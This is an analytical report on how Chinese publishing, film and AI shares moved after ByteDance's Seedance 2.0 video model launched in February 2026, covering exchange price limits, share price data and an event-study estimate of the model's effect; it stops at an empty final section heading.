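# The Chinese stock market's reaction to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in February 2026

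## The launch, the companies and the trading rules

Seedance 2.0 is an AI model that generates short video clips with sound from text, images, audio or other video. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, put it into limited testing on the weekend of 7 and 8 February 2026. On Monday 9 February, shares in Chinese publishers, film studios, short-drama producers and AI companies rose sharply, many by the daily maximum the exchanges allow. Some of these shares fell back within the week.

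ByteDance, which built the model, is not listed on any exchange, so the public could not buy its shares. Investors instead bought shares in other companies that they guessed would gain from cheaper video. How reasonable that guess was depends partly on what the model could do in February and partly on how those companies make money.

### Dating the launch

Published launch dates range from 6 to 12 February, mostly because ByteDance released the model in stages. Wallstreetcn's *What does Seedance 2.0 mean for AI applications?* (2026) gives Friday 6 February. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* dates the start of open testing to Saturday the 7th, on Jimeng (Dreamina in English), ByteDance's app for making AI pictures and video. Asia Society's *China 5*, a briefing on Chinese affairs, gives the same date. Cheng's China Daily article, *ByteDance launch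 of next-gen AI video model boosts Chinese tech stocks* (2026), dates the pre-release version to Sunday the 8th. The timeline attached to Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026) gives Monday the 9th, when the best-known reviews appeared.

Access was limited in the first days. Paying members of Jimeng could use the model, and Xiaoyunque, another ByteDance app, offered three free tries, according to Wallstreetcn. People outside mainland China had no official access, and Lu, in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access*, describes a small trade in Chinese accounts and usage credits. On the morning of Thursday 12 February, China Daily still described the model as in limited testing. ByteDance formally unveiled it that day, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *ByteDance's new AI video model goes viral* (2026).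 ByteDance's own post dated 12 February, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), already calls the model "recently launched".

Whether the model was released on the 7th or the 8th makes no difference to share prices, because the exchanges were closed on both days. Of these outlets, only Wallstreetcn dates the release to Friday the 6th. That would matter more, because the exchanges were open and an early user could have bought shares before the weekend. The formal launch on Thursday is a poor starting point for measuring the market's reaction, because investors had already been trading on the model for three full days.

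### What the model offered producers

*Seedance 2.0* (2026), a technical paper by Seed, ByteDance's AI research group, is the main description of the model. The model accepts text along with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips at a time. A producer can give it a drawing of a character, a storyboard and a clip whose camera movement it should copy, and get back a video of 4 to 15 seconds. The video can contain several shots, and the model plans the cuts between them. Characters are meant to keep the same face and clothes across shots. The model generates dialogue, sound effects and music together with the picture, so the video doesn't need to be dubbed afterwards.

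Earlier models, including ByteDance's own version 1.5, had some of these abilities, but producers complained of waste. Chinese users called the work "drawing cards", after the random prize draws in mobile games. In *Seedance 2.0开启新机遇，从IP到平台、如何看AI漫剧机会*, a report for the broker Guosen Securities, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) wrote that about 20% to 30% of generated clips were good enough to keep before version 2.0. They also wrote that a producer needed five to ten attempts for each good clip, but a rate of 20% to 30% implies between three and five.

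ByteDance's own tests show a large improvement in Seedance 2.0 over version 1.5. Raters scored clips from 1 to 5, and the company counted a score of 3 or more as usable. Among clips made from text alone, 97.6% were usable for motion, compared with 46.9% for version 1.5 and 82.8% for Kling 3.0, a rival model that the video company Kuaishou had released days earlier. For following written instructions, 85.0% were usable, and for following instructions about sound, 83.9%. Each quality was scored separately, so at most 84% of clips could have been usable on all six qualities ByteDance measured, and only about 59% would have been if the faults occurred independently. A score of 3 is also a modest standard, and only 67% of clips scored 4 or more for motion and 51% for following instructions. ByteDance designed the test itself, but the model also ranked first in April 2026 on Arena, a site where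 people vote between two clips without knowing which model made which.

None of that was public on 9 February. Investors had only ByteDance's demonstration clips and early users' accounts, and The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* warned at the time that the company had almost certainly picked the clips from a larger batch. Several outlets also overstated the resolution as 2K, while *Seedance 2.0* lists native output of 480p and 720p. The same paper acknowledges errors in lip movement when several people speak and weaknesses in keeping several characters consistent at once. These faults matter for drama, which is mostly dialogue. Clips are also limited to 15 seconds, so a two-minute episode needs at least eight of them, which someone has to edit into a story.

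Producers bought the model anyway. Short-drama makers later told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that it beat existing models on multi-shot storytelling, consistency and synchronised sound, according to Cheng Zi's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*. Versions 1.0 and 1.5 had trailed Kling in China, which made a ByteDance lead newsworthy.

### First reactions and the ban on real faces

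Two well-known testers did much to make the model known beyond specialists. One was Feng Ji, who runs Game Science, the studio behind the hit game *Black Myth: Wukong*. He called Seedance 2.0 "the strongest video generation model on the planet". He also predicted that the cost of ordinary video would stop following the logic of the film and television industry and keep falling, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Seedance 2.0 signals big shift in AI sector*. Investors were acting on a similar argument that week.

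The other tester was Pan Tianhong, known online as Tim, who founded the technology video channel MediaStorm. In a video posted on Monday 9 February, he called the results "terrifying" and predicted that an "AI tsunami" would sweep away traditional film and television production. He was alarmed because he had uploaded a photograph of his face, with no recording of his voice, and the model produced speech nearly identical to his own. It also recreated his office and a view of him from behind. The post drew millions of views, and by Thursday the topic had passed 70 million on the microblogging site Weibo, according to Sixth Tone. Tang, who makes AI videos for a living and works closely with Jimeng, told the outlet that a one-minute video now took her about half a day instead of three or four days. Her estimate is more measurable than Pan's reaction and concerns working time, which producers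 pay for, but both are early impressions, and her tie to Jimeng gives her a reason to be generous.

ByteDance reacted to Pan's test within hours. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reported that on the same Monday the operators of Jimeng said they would no longer accept photos or videos resembling real people as references. They cited user feedback and the need for a healthy creative environment. Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that ByteDance had not explained the change and interpreted it as an attempt to head off risk. The two accounts are compatible if Jimeng's wording is too general to count as an explanation. Jimeng and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, added a step in which users record their own face and voice before making a digital double of themselves. By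 the formal launch, users could use a real person's likeness only if they verified their identity or held legal permission.

The restriction probably had little effect on makers of animated drama, since their characters are drawn. It mattered more to anyone hoping to make realistic drama with real actors' faces. Copyright was a separate issue, which the agent of the Hong Kong actor Stephen Chow had raised in the first days and ByteDance had not settled.

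### Short dramas and AI comic dramas

Most of the business hopes for Seedance 2.0 concerned short dramas, which are serials made for phones, with episodes of a minute or two. Viewers watch them on apps such as Hongguo and Douyin, both owned by ByteDance, or inside the messaging app WeChat. Some services show the episodes free and make their money from advertising. On WeChat, the first episodes are usually free and viewers pay for the rest.

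An AI comic drama (AI *manju* in Chinese) is an animated short drama made largely with AI. Many adapt web novels, which are long works of fiction serialized online. Others animate existing comics, and a cruder kind builds jokes around internet memes. Zhang and colleagues describe the viewers of comic dramas as mostly men, with the largest group aged 24 to 30. They say most viewers of live-action short dramas are over 30, and stories aimed at women hold about 70% of that market. If they are right, comic dramas were attracting new viewers as well as taking them from older formats.

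The comic-drama market was growing fast before anyone had used Seedance 2.0. Zhang and colleagues cite DataEye, a Chinese data firm, which valued the market at 16.8 billion yuan in 2025 and forecast 24 billion for 2026, nearly half the size of China's cinema market. Comic dramas rose from 5% of short-drama views in June 2025 to 35% in December. Counts of titles vary much more. An industry association counted 2,902 AI animated short dramas across all platforms from January to August 2025, while DataEye counted more than 60,000 comic dramas on Douyin alone over the full year. The longer period cannot explain a twentyfold gap, so DataEye's category is evidently wider and includes meme animations and other work not made entirely by AI. The 16.8 billion yuan is therefore better read as the size of the market that AI video could enter than as money AI video had already earned.

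Platforms were competing for this material with cash. Douyin promised owners of the underlying stories 90% to 95% of net revenue from free viewing, and opened more than 60,000 novels from ByteDance's fiction app for adaptation. The video site Bilibili offered to cover 30% to 100% of production costs. The terms favoured companies with stories to adapt, but their investors also faced a risk, because ByteDance set many of the terms and owned the model, two of the largest outlets and a big library of novels.

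### The companies investors could buy

Chinese traders often buy a group of shares linked to a theme in the news and call them concept stocks, whether or not the companies earn much from the theme. The Seedance group included companies with very different grounds for expecting to benefit.

Owners of web novels had the most direct connection to Seedance 2.0. They hold IP, the rights to stories and characters that others can adapt, and most of those stories had never been adapted for the screen because filming them cost too much. COL Group made several hundred comic dramas in 2025 and planned 1,000 for 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. iReader, which runs a reading app, had opened more than 10,000 novels to outside producers in December 2025. China Literature had offered 100,000 and had invested in a leading maker of comic dramas. All three had these plans before Seedance 2.0, so the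 model could speed up a business they were already in.

Studios were less certain to benefit, because a tool that cuts their costs also cuts every competitor's. Huace, a television producer, could make more than 80 short dramas a year and had its own AI tools for scripts. Huanrui Century held adaptation rights and a catalogue of older series that it could recut into short episodes. Enlight is best known for films, including animated ones. Perfect World, a video game maker with a film and television arm, had tried turning its games into short dramas.

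It is harder to argue that Hengdian Film, which runs cinemas, would benefit, because cheap video for phones has no obvious way of increasing cinema attendance. Visual China, which licenses photographs and footage, appealed to investors who believed AI developers would pay for training material, but the launch did not commit ByteDance to buying from it.

Brokers' lists of beneficiaries may contain errors. For example, Zhang and colleagues attribute the overseas drama app DramaWave to Huace in one entry and to Kunlun Tech in two others.

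| Company | Main business | Where its shares trade | Largest move allowed in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| COL Group | Web novels, short dramas | Shenzhen, ChiNext board | 20% |
| iReader | Web novels | Shanghai, main board | 10% |
| China Literature | Web novels | Hong Kong | No daily limit |
| Huace | Television series, short dramas | Shenzhen, ChiNext board | 20% |
| Huanrui Century | Television series | Shenzhen, main board | 10% |
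| Enlight | Films, animation | Shenzhen, ChiNext board | 20% |
| Hengdian Film | Cinemas | Shanghai, main board | 10% |
| Perfect World | Video games, television | Shenzhen, main board | 10% |
| Visual China | Photographs and footage | Shenzhen, main board | 10% |

### Price limits, same-day selling and disclosure

All but one of these companies trade as A-shares, the yuan-denominated shares of Chinese companies in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Beijing. The exchanges limit an A-share's move from the previous day's close to 10% on the main boards and 20% on ChiNext, Shenzhen's board for younger companies. Traders call a share limit-up when it rises by the maximum and limit-down when it falls by the maximum. On the first day, COL Group rose by 20% while Shanghai Film and Perfect World rose by 10%, according to Shah (2026), in *ByteDance launches Seedance 2.0, sparking major rally in AI stocks*. Each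 share rose by the maximum its board allowed, so the difference does not mean that investors were twice as keen on COL.

Trading continues at limit-up, and investors can still buy at the capped price if someone will sell. Unfilled orders pile up, and investors often resubmit them the next morning. If investors decide overnight that a company is worth 25% more, a ChiNext share needs two days to rise that far and a main-board share needs three. A run of limit-up days can therefore reflect a single piece of news rather than fresh news each day.

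A second rule prevents anyone who buys an A-share from selling it until the next trading day. On Monday 9 February, only people who already held these shares could sell them, and that day's buyers could not take a profit until Tuesday. Hong Kong has neither restriction, so China Literature's price could make its whole move at once. Individuals also do most of the trading in A-shares, while funds and other institutions dominate in many Western markets. This is one common explanation for why a theme can lift the share prices of companies that earn little revenue from it.

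The exchanges require some disclosure when prices move this fast. The basic measure is deviation. Shenzhen Stock Exchange's *《深圳证券交易所交易规则（2021年3月修订）》修订对照表* (2021), a table of rule changes, defines it as the share's percentage change minus that of the matching market index. When a share's deviation is among the five largest that day and reaches 7 percentage points in either direction, the exchange names the five brokerage offices that bought the most of it and the five that sold the most.

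A company must publish an abnormal-fluctuation notice if its share price's daily deviations from the index add up to 20 points within three consecutive trading days on the main board, or 30 points on ChiNext. Its managers must check whether they or the controlling shareholder hold any important information that the public lacks, and many use the notice to warn that the price has risen more than the business justifies. If the index rises 1% a day, a main-board share that rises by its 10% daily limit adds 9 points of deviation a day and reaches the threshold on the third day. A ChiNext share, with a 20% limit, adds 19 points a day and reaches its threshold on the second. ChiNext companies whose shares rose by the limit on both Monday and Tuesday would therefore have had to publish notices by Wednesday 11 February, the day before ByteDance formally launched the model.

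## What share prices did from 9 to 25 February

The shares that led the rise on Monday 9 February kept rising on Tuesday, but their prices diverged from Wednesday. By Friday 13 February, shares in companies that owned web novels had kept large gains, while shares in at least one cinema chain were below their price before the launch. The exchanges then closed for the Chinese New Year holiday. When they reopened on Tuesday 24 February, the wider market rose, but some film shares fell steeply.

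### The rise on 9 and 10 February

On Monday iReader, COL Group, Shanghai Film and Perfect World all rose by their daily limits, Caixin reported. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen, rose 1.4% that day, according to IBTimes. A rise in line with the index would account for about a seventh of Perfect World's 10% gain and a smaller share of COL's 20%.

In Hong Kong, China Literature rose more than 9% during the morning. It was up 8.19%, at HK$37.24, when an automated news feed published Stock News' *CHINA LIT Shares Surge Over 9% as ByteDance's AI Video Model Impresses*. COL, a mainland company in the same business, rose more than twice as much that day and might have risen further without the daily price limit.

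On Tuesday the rise spread to more film companies. Finet (2026), a Hong Kong financial news site, listed nine film and cinema shares that closed limit-up. Enlight and Jiecheng, both on ChiNext, rose 20%. Huanrui Century, China Film, Jinyi, Alpha, Wanda Film, Shanghai Film and Hengdian Film rose 10%. iReader and Decai, a construction company with a newly founded drama subsidiary, also rose 10%, so at least eleven shares closed limit-up. Finet attributed the gains to advance ticket sales for the holiday's films as well as to Seedance. Ticket sales matter most to Jinyi, Wanda and Hengdian, which run cinemas.

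These moves can be checked against closing prices in two brokers' reports. *《异环》三测及字节 AI 视频模型惊艳，继续布局游戏/多模态 AI 应用* (Fang, 2026), a weekly report for Kaiyuan Securities, lists closing prices for Friday 6 February, the last trading day before the weekend of the launch. *Seedance2.0 推动 AIGC 进入卡尔达肖夫指数* (Zhu, 2026), a note for Huaxin Securities, lists them for Tuesday 10 February.

From Friday's close to Tuesday's, Hengdian rose 21%, from 33.40 to 40.41 yuan. A main-board share can rise that far in two days only by reaching its daily limit on both. Shanghai Film also reached its limit on both days. Wanda rose 10.4% over the two days. Since it rose by its full 10% on Tuesday, it must have closed on Monday at about 12.61 yuan, compared with 12.56 on Friday. Monday's buyers therefore favoured Hengdian over Wanda, and cheaper video cannot explain why, since both companies run cinemas. Hengdian had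 already risen 31% in the week before the launch, and some traders may have been buying because the price was rising.

Perfect World's rise slowed to 4.4% on Tuesday, when it closed at 22.47 yuan, 14.8% above its close before the launch. Because this close was below the daily limit, buyers and sellers could both trade freely at that price, which makes it more informative than a limit-up. Huace, which has a 20% daily limit, gained 25.9% over the two days.

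Film and drama companies in Hong Kong rose much less than their mainland counterparts on Tuesday. According to Finet's closing figures, Damai Entertainment rose 6.12%, the drama producers Linmon and Strawbear 5.42% and 3.75%, Shaw Brothers 3.17% and the ticketing company Maoyan 2.93%. None of them faced a cap, so these rises reflect Hong Kong investors' full reaction that day. The companies differ from those on the mainland, which weakens the comparison, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain why shares rose 3% to 6% in Hong Kong and 10% to 20% on the mainland.

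### The split from 11 to 13 February

On Wednesday 11 February iReader and Decai rose by the limit again, while cinema operators fell, some of them by the limit. Jinyi, a cinema operator, closed at 13.25 yuan before the launch, rose 10% on Tuesday, and ended the week at 12.32, according to Kaiyuan's next weekly report, *节后继续聚焦 AI入口商业化、重磅新游及长青游戏* (Fang, 2026). If Jinyi was flat on Monday, as Wanda nearly was, it lost about 15% from Wednesday to Friday.

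Hengdian lost at least 9% from Tuesday to Friday, erasing more than half of its gain from Monday and Tuesday. This estimate relies on the same report, in which Fang ranks the ten media shares that rose most that week, the tenth of which gained 10.13%. Hengdian had topped the previous week's ranking but is not in this one, so it gained at most 10.13% over the week and closed on Friday at 36.78 yuan or lower.

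ByteDance formally launched the model on Thursday 12 February. That day, iReader and Decai rose by the daily limit for the fourth trading day in a row, while Huanrui and the film company Bona fell sharply, Ye (2026) reported in the Securities Times article *AI漫剧概念受市场追捧 多只个股提示风险*. That evening, iReader and Decai warned investors that AI drama contributed little to their business.

A court had ordered one of Huanrui's shareholders to sell shares, and that shareholder sold 7 million, 0.71% of the company, in block trades on Tuesday and Wednesday. Huanrui disclosed the sales on Thursday, according to its later abnormal-fluctuation notice, *股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026). Up to 16 million more shares could still be sold. The sales may have added to Thursday's fall, but Huanrui had announced the court order in mid-January, so attentive investors had been expecting them for a month.

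iReader rose 61.11% over the week, the most of any media share in Fang's ranking. Five rises of 10% in a row come to 1.1⁵, or 1.6105, a gain of 61.05%, and the small difference arises because exchanges round prices to the nearest hundredth of a yuan. So iReader closed limit-up on all five days. No main-board share could have risen further that week, which means the figure measures the rule and only sets a minimum for what buyers would have paid.

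Many of iReader's shareholders were willing to sell to them. Its turnover rate, the percentage of its tradable shares that change hands in a day, rose from 5.11% to 15.12% between 2 and 13 February, according to iReader's *股票交易异常波动暨风险提示公告* (2026). At the higher rate, trading volume would equal all of its tradable shares in about seven days. iReader also reported that its share price rose 52.31% over those ten trading days. That was less than its rise over the last five, so the price had fallen about 5.5% in the week before the launch, while Hengdian's had risen.

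One of the sellers was a large shareholder, Beijing Liangzi Yuedong Technology. iReader's *关于持股 5%以上股东权益变动触及 5%刻度的提示性公告* (2026) reports that Liangzi Yuedong sold 5.4 million shares on the open market between 4 November 2025 and 12 February 2026, cutting its stake from 6.23% to just under 5%. The selling ended on the day of the fourth limit-up, but it began three months before Seedance 2.0 became public, so the rally cannot have prompted all of it.

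China Literature also rose on Friday, gaining nearly 8% during the day while the Hong Kong market fell. Stock News' *CHINA LIT Defies Market Downturn with Near 8% Surge* (2026) attributed the rise to the model's popularity abroad and a comment by Elon Musk. The share closed at HK$39.50, up about 3% on the day. It had no price limit, but its HK$5.08 gain over the week still came in stages, with more than half of it by Monday morning.

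The table combines closing prices from Fang's and Zhu's reports. For iReader, Jiecheng, Enlight and Visual China, the 6 February price is calculated from the 13 February close and the week's percentage change. Dashes mark closing prices missing from the reports. China Literature's prices are in Hong Kong dollars and the rest are in yuan.

| Company | 6 Feb | 10 Feb | 13 Feb | Change, 6 to 10 Feb | Change, 6 to 13 Feb |
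|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iReader | 23.35 | – | 37.62 | – | +61.1% |
| Jiecheng | 5.87 | – | 8.00 | – | +36.3% |
| Enlight | 20.46 | – | 27.22 | – | +33.0% |
| COL Group | 29.40 | – | 36.30 | – | +23.5% |
| China Literature | 34.42 | – | 39.50 | – | +14.8% |
| Visual China | 25.81 | – | 29.54 | – | +14.5% |
| Kunlun Tech | 54.80 | – | 60.39 | – | +10.2% |
| Kingnet | 22.26 | 24.42 | 24.51 | +9.7% | +10.1% |
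| Perfect World | 19.57 | 22.47 | 21.42 | +14.8% | +9.5% |
| Huace | 8.92 | 11.23 | 9.44 | +25.9% | +5.8% |
| BlueFocus | 18.97 | 19.62 | 19.00 | +3.4% | +0.2% |
| Jinyi | 13.25 | – | 12.32 | – | −7.0% |
| Shanghai Film | 29.57 | 35.78 | – | +21.0% | – |
| Hengdian Film | 33.40 | 40.41 | – | +21.0% | – |
| Wanda Film | 12.56 | 13.87 | – | +10.4% | – |

Among the companies with all three prices and a sizeable early gain, Huace lost the largest share of that gain. Its shares rose 2.31 yuan by Tuesday, then lost 1.79 yuan, a little over three quarters of the gain, by Friday. Perfect World lost just over a third of its gain. The market's weakness explains little of Huace's fall. The CSI 300 rose 1.4% on Monday and finished the week up 0.36%, so it fell about 1% over the other four days, while Huace fell 16% in three.

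Returns depended heavily on the day an investor bought. Someone who paid COL's limit price of 35.28 yuan on Monday was only 2.9% ahead by Friday, because 20 points of the week's 23.5% rise came on the first day and went to people who already owned the share. Someone who bought Perfect World at Monday's limit price was down 0.5% by Friday. Anyone who bought Huace at Tuesday's close could not sell until Wednesday, because of the rule against same-day selling, and was down 15.9% if they held until Friday. iReader was the exception, as a buyer who could find a seller at Monday's limit price was up 46% by Friday.

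COL's market value rose by 5 billion yuan, from 21.4 billion to 26.4 billion, according to Fang's figures. That increase is close to a third of DataEye's figure for the value of the whole comic-drama market in 2025. The two sums are not directly comparable, because a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, but the increase gives an idea of how much growth COL's new buyers expected.

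### Which kinds of company gained

Mainland media shares as a group rose 3.51% over the week, according to Fang, against 0.41% for the Shanghai Composite, the broad index of that exchange. Fang divides the media sector into seven parts:

| Part of the media sector | Change, 9 to 13 February |
|---|---|
| Film and television | +12.51% |
| Internet | +3.43% |
| Broadcasting | +2.51% |
| Publishing | +1.77% |
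| Marketing | +0.88% |
| Sport | +0.15% |
| Games | −2.03% |

Film and television shares rose far more than other media shares, whose moves were not unusual for a week when technology shares in general were rising. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies on a separate Shanghai board, has no particular link to video but gained 3.37%, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *沪市市场运行情况例行发布* (2026). Buyers had picked out the companies that make and show films rather than treating the model as good news for all media.

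Individual companies varied widely around these averages. Games fell as a group, but Perfect World and Kingnet each gained around 10%. Perfect World also makes television, but it was testing a heavily promoted new game that week, so its rise is weak evidence about AI video. Among the studios, Enlight gained 33% and Huace 6%, though both trade on ChiNext under the same price limit and both stood to save money on production. Enlight's animation work may explain some of the gap, because the ban on real faces doesn't affect drawn characters.

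By Friday the gains made more sense than they had on Tuesday. All three owners of web novels, which had the most direct business reason to benefit, had kept double-digit gains, while the cinemas, which had the weakest reason, had given up much or all of theirs. But the gains at two other companies are evidence that investors had not spent the second half of the week sorting good claims from bad. Decai, whose drama subsidiary was about ten weeks old, kept rising by the daily limit through Thursday, and Visual China was up 14.5% on the hope that AI developers would pay for its pictures.

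Gains also varied widely among the three web-novel companies, with iReader up 61%, COL 23% and China Literature 15%. China Literature had offered ten times as many novels for adaptation as iReader, so library size cannot explain the order. Differences between mainland and Hong Kong trading may help explain it, but COL also trades on the mainland and rose much less than iReader.

The companies most obviously at risk from cheap AI video were Kuaishou, whose Kling model competes with Seedance, and video sites that pay for expensive series. Kuaishou closed at HK$68.45 on 13 February. Fang lists the ten biggest weekly gains and the ten biggest losses among leading media companies in Hong Kong, and Kuaishou is in neither list. The ranking probably covers Kuaishou, since the same report recommends its shares. If so, the change in its share price that week was between a fall of 1.4% and a rise of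 4.2%. Investors evidently did not think that ByteDance's new model had seriously damaged Kling. They may have thought that demand for AI video was growing fast enough for both.

iQiyi, a Chinese streaming site with shares in New York, fell 8.63% to $1.80. That would fit the idea that studios' savings are a threat to a company whose expensive series keep subscribers paying. However, other Chinese companies listed in New York fell by similar amounts in the same week. Huya, which streams video games, lost 8.15%, the travel agency Trip.com lost 8.37% and the tutoring company TAL lost 9.93%. AI video has little bearing on travel or tutoring, so iQiyi's fall probably had a broader cause.

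### The falls after the holiday

Mainland investors could not trade for ten days after Friday 13 February because of the Lunar New Year holiday. News about AI video during the break was mostly favourable. ByteDance's model helped to make the visuals for several performances in the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's Lunar New Year's Eve show. When trading resumed on Tuesday 24 February, the Shanghai Composite rose 0.87% and the Shenzhen Component Index rose 1.36%, according to China Daily's *A shares off to early gallop on new tech* (2026). Investors traded over 2.2 trillion yuan of shares, nearly 11% more than on the last day before the holiday.

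Huanrui's share price still fell more than 20 percentage points relative to the index over 12, 13 and 24 February, enough to require the company to publish a notice on the 24th. The decline began before the holiday and resumed after it.

Hengdian fell faster, dropping more than 20 points relative to the index in two days, 24 and 25 February, according to its *股票交易异常波动公告* (2026). The company said it knew of no undisclosed information that could explain the fall. The exchange limits daily falls to 10%, so Hengdian must have closed at or near the limit on both days. The broader market rose that week, with the Shanghai Composite gaining 1.98% over four trading days, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Because Hengdian operates cinemas, the holiday box office, which investors had watched while they could not trade, may have mattered more to it than anything ByteDance did.

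Two falls of that size from a price of 36.78 yuan or less would have left Hengdian's shares at about 30 yuan on 25 February. They had closed at 33.40 yuan on the last trading day before the launch weekend, so an investor who held them throughout would have lost roughly a tenth of their money, even though the price rose by the maximum allowed on each of the first two days.

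## How much of the rise was due to Seedance

Hengdian's shares had been climbing for more than a week before Seedance 2.0 appeared, so a rise after the launch was not always a reaction to it. Attributing a rise to one piece of news requires estimating how the price would have moved without it. Such estimates suggest that Seedance, together with a wider interest in AI comic dramas, was the most likely main cause of the gains for owners of web novels, but they mostly suggest other causes for the cinema chains' gains.

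### How an event study works

Economists usually estimate this with an event study. They first choose an event window, the days over which investors probably reacted. For Seedance, the window starts on Monday 9 February, the first trading day after the launch weekend. A window that ends the same day excludes most other news, but the daily price limits cut off part of the reaction. A window that runs to Friday 13 February gives shares time to move past the first day's limit, but includes four more days of unrelated news. The choice can strongly affect the estimate for a share like Huace, which lost most of its early gain by Friday.

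The next step is to estimate the return the share would normally have earned, given what the market did. Subtracting this expected return from the actual one leaves the abnormal return (AR):

AR = R(share) − [a + b × R(market)]

R(share) and R(market) are the day's percentage changes. b is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and a is the share's usual daily change when the market is flat. Analysts calculate both from a period before the event. *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (Li, 2025), a study of Chinese AI shares after the release of DeepSeek's language model, used 120 trading days ending 20 days before the launch, so that the launch could not distort the estimates. Adding up the daily abnormal returns gives the total for the window.

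The market-adjusted return is a simpler version that sets a to 0 and b to 1. It is the share's return minus the market's, which is the deviation the exchanges monitor.

Finally, analysts test whether the remainder is unusual, normally by comparing it with the share's typical day-to-day variation in the earlier period. Price limits weaken this test because they cap the remainder.

### Abnormal returns for COL and for film shares

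COL rose 20% on Monday 9 February, while the CSI 300 rose 1.4%, so COL's market-adjusted return was 18.6 percentage points. If COL usually moved twice as much as the market, its expected return would be 2.8% and its abnormal return 17.2 percentage points. The market could explain the whole rise only if COL usually moved about 14 times as much as the market, which is far more than any ordinary share does.

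A single limit-up is not especially rare. *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) found that about 2% of ordinary Shenzhen shares closed at their upper limit on an average day between 2012 and 2015, when the limit was 10%. COL's 20% rise was a bigger move. iReader, a company in the same business, also reached its own limit that day, which is stronger evidence of a shared cause than the size of COL's rise.

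The choice of benchmark matters more over the full week. The table uses closing prices and sector returns from Fang's weekly reports and includes the week before the launch for comparison.

| | Return | Minus the CSI 300 | Minus all media shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| COL, 9 to 13 February | +23.47% | +23.11 points | +19.96 points |
| Film and television shares, 9 to 13 February | +12.51% | +12.15 points | +9.00 points |
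| Film and television shares, 2 to 6 February | +4.29% | +5.62 points | +7.53 points |

A share's gain over the CSI 300 still includes the effect of anything that lifted media shares in general. Its gain over the media sector excludes that effect, but also part of the Seedance effect, because the sector's average includes the shares that Seedance lifted. For COL, the two measures are close, at 20 and 23 points.

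The estimates are much further apart for film and television shares, which had already beaten the rest of the market in the week before the launch. Their lead over the CSI 300 grew by 6.5 points in the launch week, but their lead over other media shares grew by only 1.5 points. Someone who expected the earlier trend to continue could therefore conclude that Seedance had added very little.

That conclusion is probably too harsh, because different companies led the two weeks. The cinema operators Hengdian, Jinyi and Wanda were among the ten biggest gainers in the media sector before the launch. In the launch week, iReader, Jiecheng and Enlight led, and Jinyi fell 7%. Enlight rose 33%, which a fading cinema rally cannot explain.

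The rise in media shares as a whole is weaker evidence. *从春节档到 AI 春晚 迎 2026 年新篇章关注 AIGC* (Zhu, 2026), a weekly report for Huaxin Securities, shows the sector up 8.4% over the previous month while the CSI 300 fell 2.8%, a lead of roughly 2.5 points a week. In the launch week the sector beat the index by 3.15 points, barely more than that. An event study that used only that month to estimate its intercept, a, would find almost no effect on media shares in general.

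### Other possible causes

Monday's rise in media shares does not look like a rebound from earlier losses. Shares that have fallen often recover some of the loss, and media shares had fallen 3.24% in the week before the launch, but a rebound should have been strongest in the parts of the sector that had fallen furthest. Games companies had lost 8.76% and lost another 2.03%, while film and television shares did better despite having no loss to recover. A rebound does fit Kingnet, a games company that fell 10.67% before the launch and rose 10.1% after it, ending the launch week slightly below its price of two weeks earlier.

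Advance ticket sales are a stronger rival explanation, because they opened on the day of the rally, Monday 9 February. They passed 100 million yuan by Tuesday afternoon, according to Stock News' *MAOYAN ENT Shares Surge Over 4% in Late Trading* (2026). An event study cannot separate two pieces of news that arrive on the same day, but comparing companies can help. Cinema ticket sales do little for iReader and COL, but if they had driven the rally, Maoyan, which sells tickets, should have gained a good deal. Late on Friday its shares traded at HK$7.46, 1.4% above their price before the launch.

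Wanda's shares also barely moved on Monday, although Zhu lists the company as an investor in at least four of the holiday's films. They rose by the daily limit on Tuesday, as early sales figures came in. Ticket sales may therefore explain part of Tuesday's rise in cinema shares, but they don't explain Monday's rise in web-novel shares well. A government plan to promote spending around cinemas came later. Stock News' *2026 Chinese New Year Film Pre-sales Surpass 160 Million Yuan* (2026) reported it on Friday, after cinema shares had dropped.

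Kuaishou had released Kling 3.0 on Wednesday 4 February. It could turn a script into a sequence of shots, keep a character consistent from reference pictures and make clips of up to 15 seconds, so it overlapped heavily with Seedance. The exchanges were open for the rest of that week, and investors could have bought the same shares for the same reason, but they mostly did not. iReader's price fell about 5.5% that week, and no owner of web novels was among Fang's ten biggest gainers. Investors may have judged Seedance to be much better, or its wider publicity may have brought in buyers who had never heard of Kling, and share prices fit both explanations.

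Perfect World's rise is weak evidence about AI video because the test of *异环*, its open-world game set in a city, went well. By 8 February, four days after the test opened, more than 20 million people had registered on the game's website. Fang expected the game to earn far more than the studio's earlier hit, which took over 3 billion yuan in its first year.

iReader's news is harder to treat as a separate cause. On 8 February a trade outlet reported that it had launched Paoman, a platform where producers can make AI comic dramas from works in its library and share the revenue. The launch may help to explain why iReader's shares rose far more than COL's. But a better video model makes such a platform more useful, so investors could have been reacting to the two together. COL had begun public tests of a similar tool on 25 January, and Tencent released an app for comic dramas on 4 February.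 COL's directors and executives had also announced on 3 February that they planned to sell shares, which may have discouraged some buyers.

General excitement about AI is another possible explanation for the rise. Alibaba was spending 3 billion yuan on a holiday promotion for its chatbot, and Zhu was recommending AI marketing companies as well as film companies. One of those marketing companies, BlueFocus, works closely with ByteDance's cloud business, but its shares gained only 0.2% over the launch week after losing 18.69% the week before. If investors had wanted any company connected with AI, or even with ByteDance, BlueFocus should have done better.

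### Hengdian's rally before the launch

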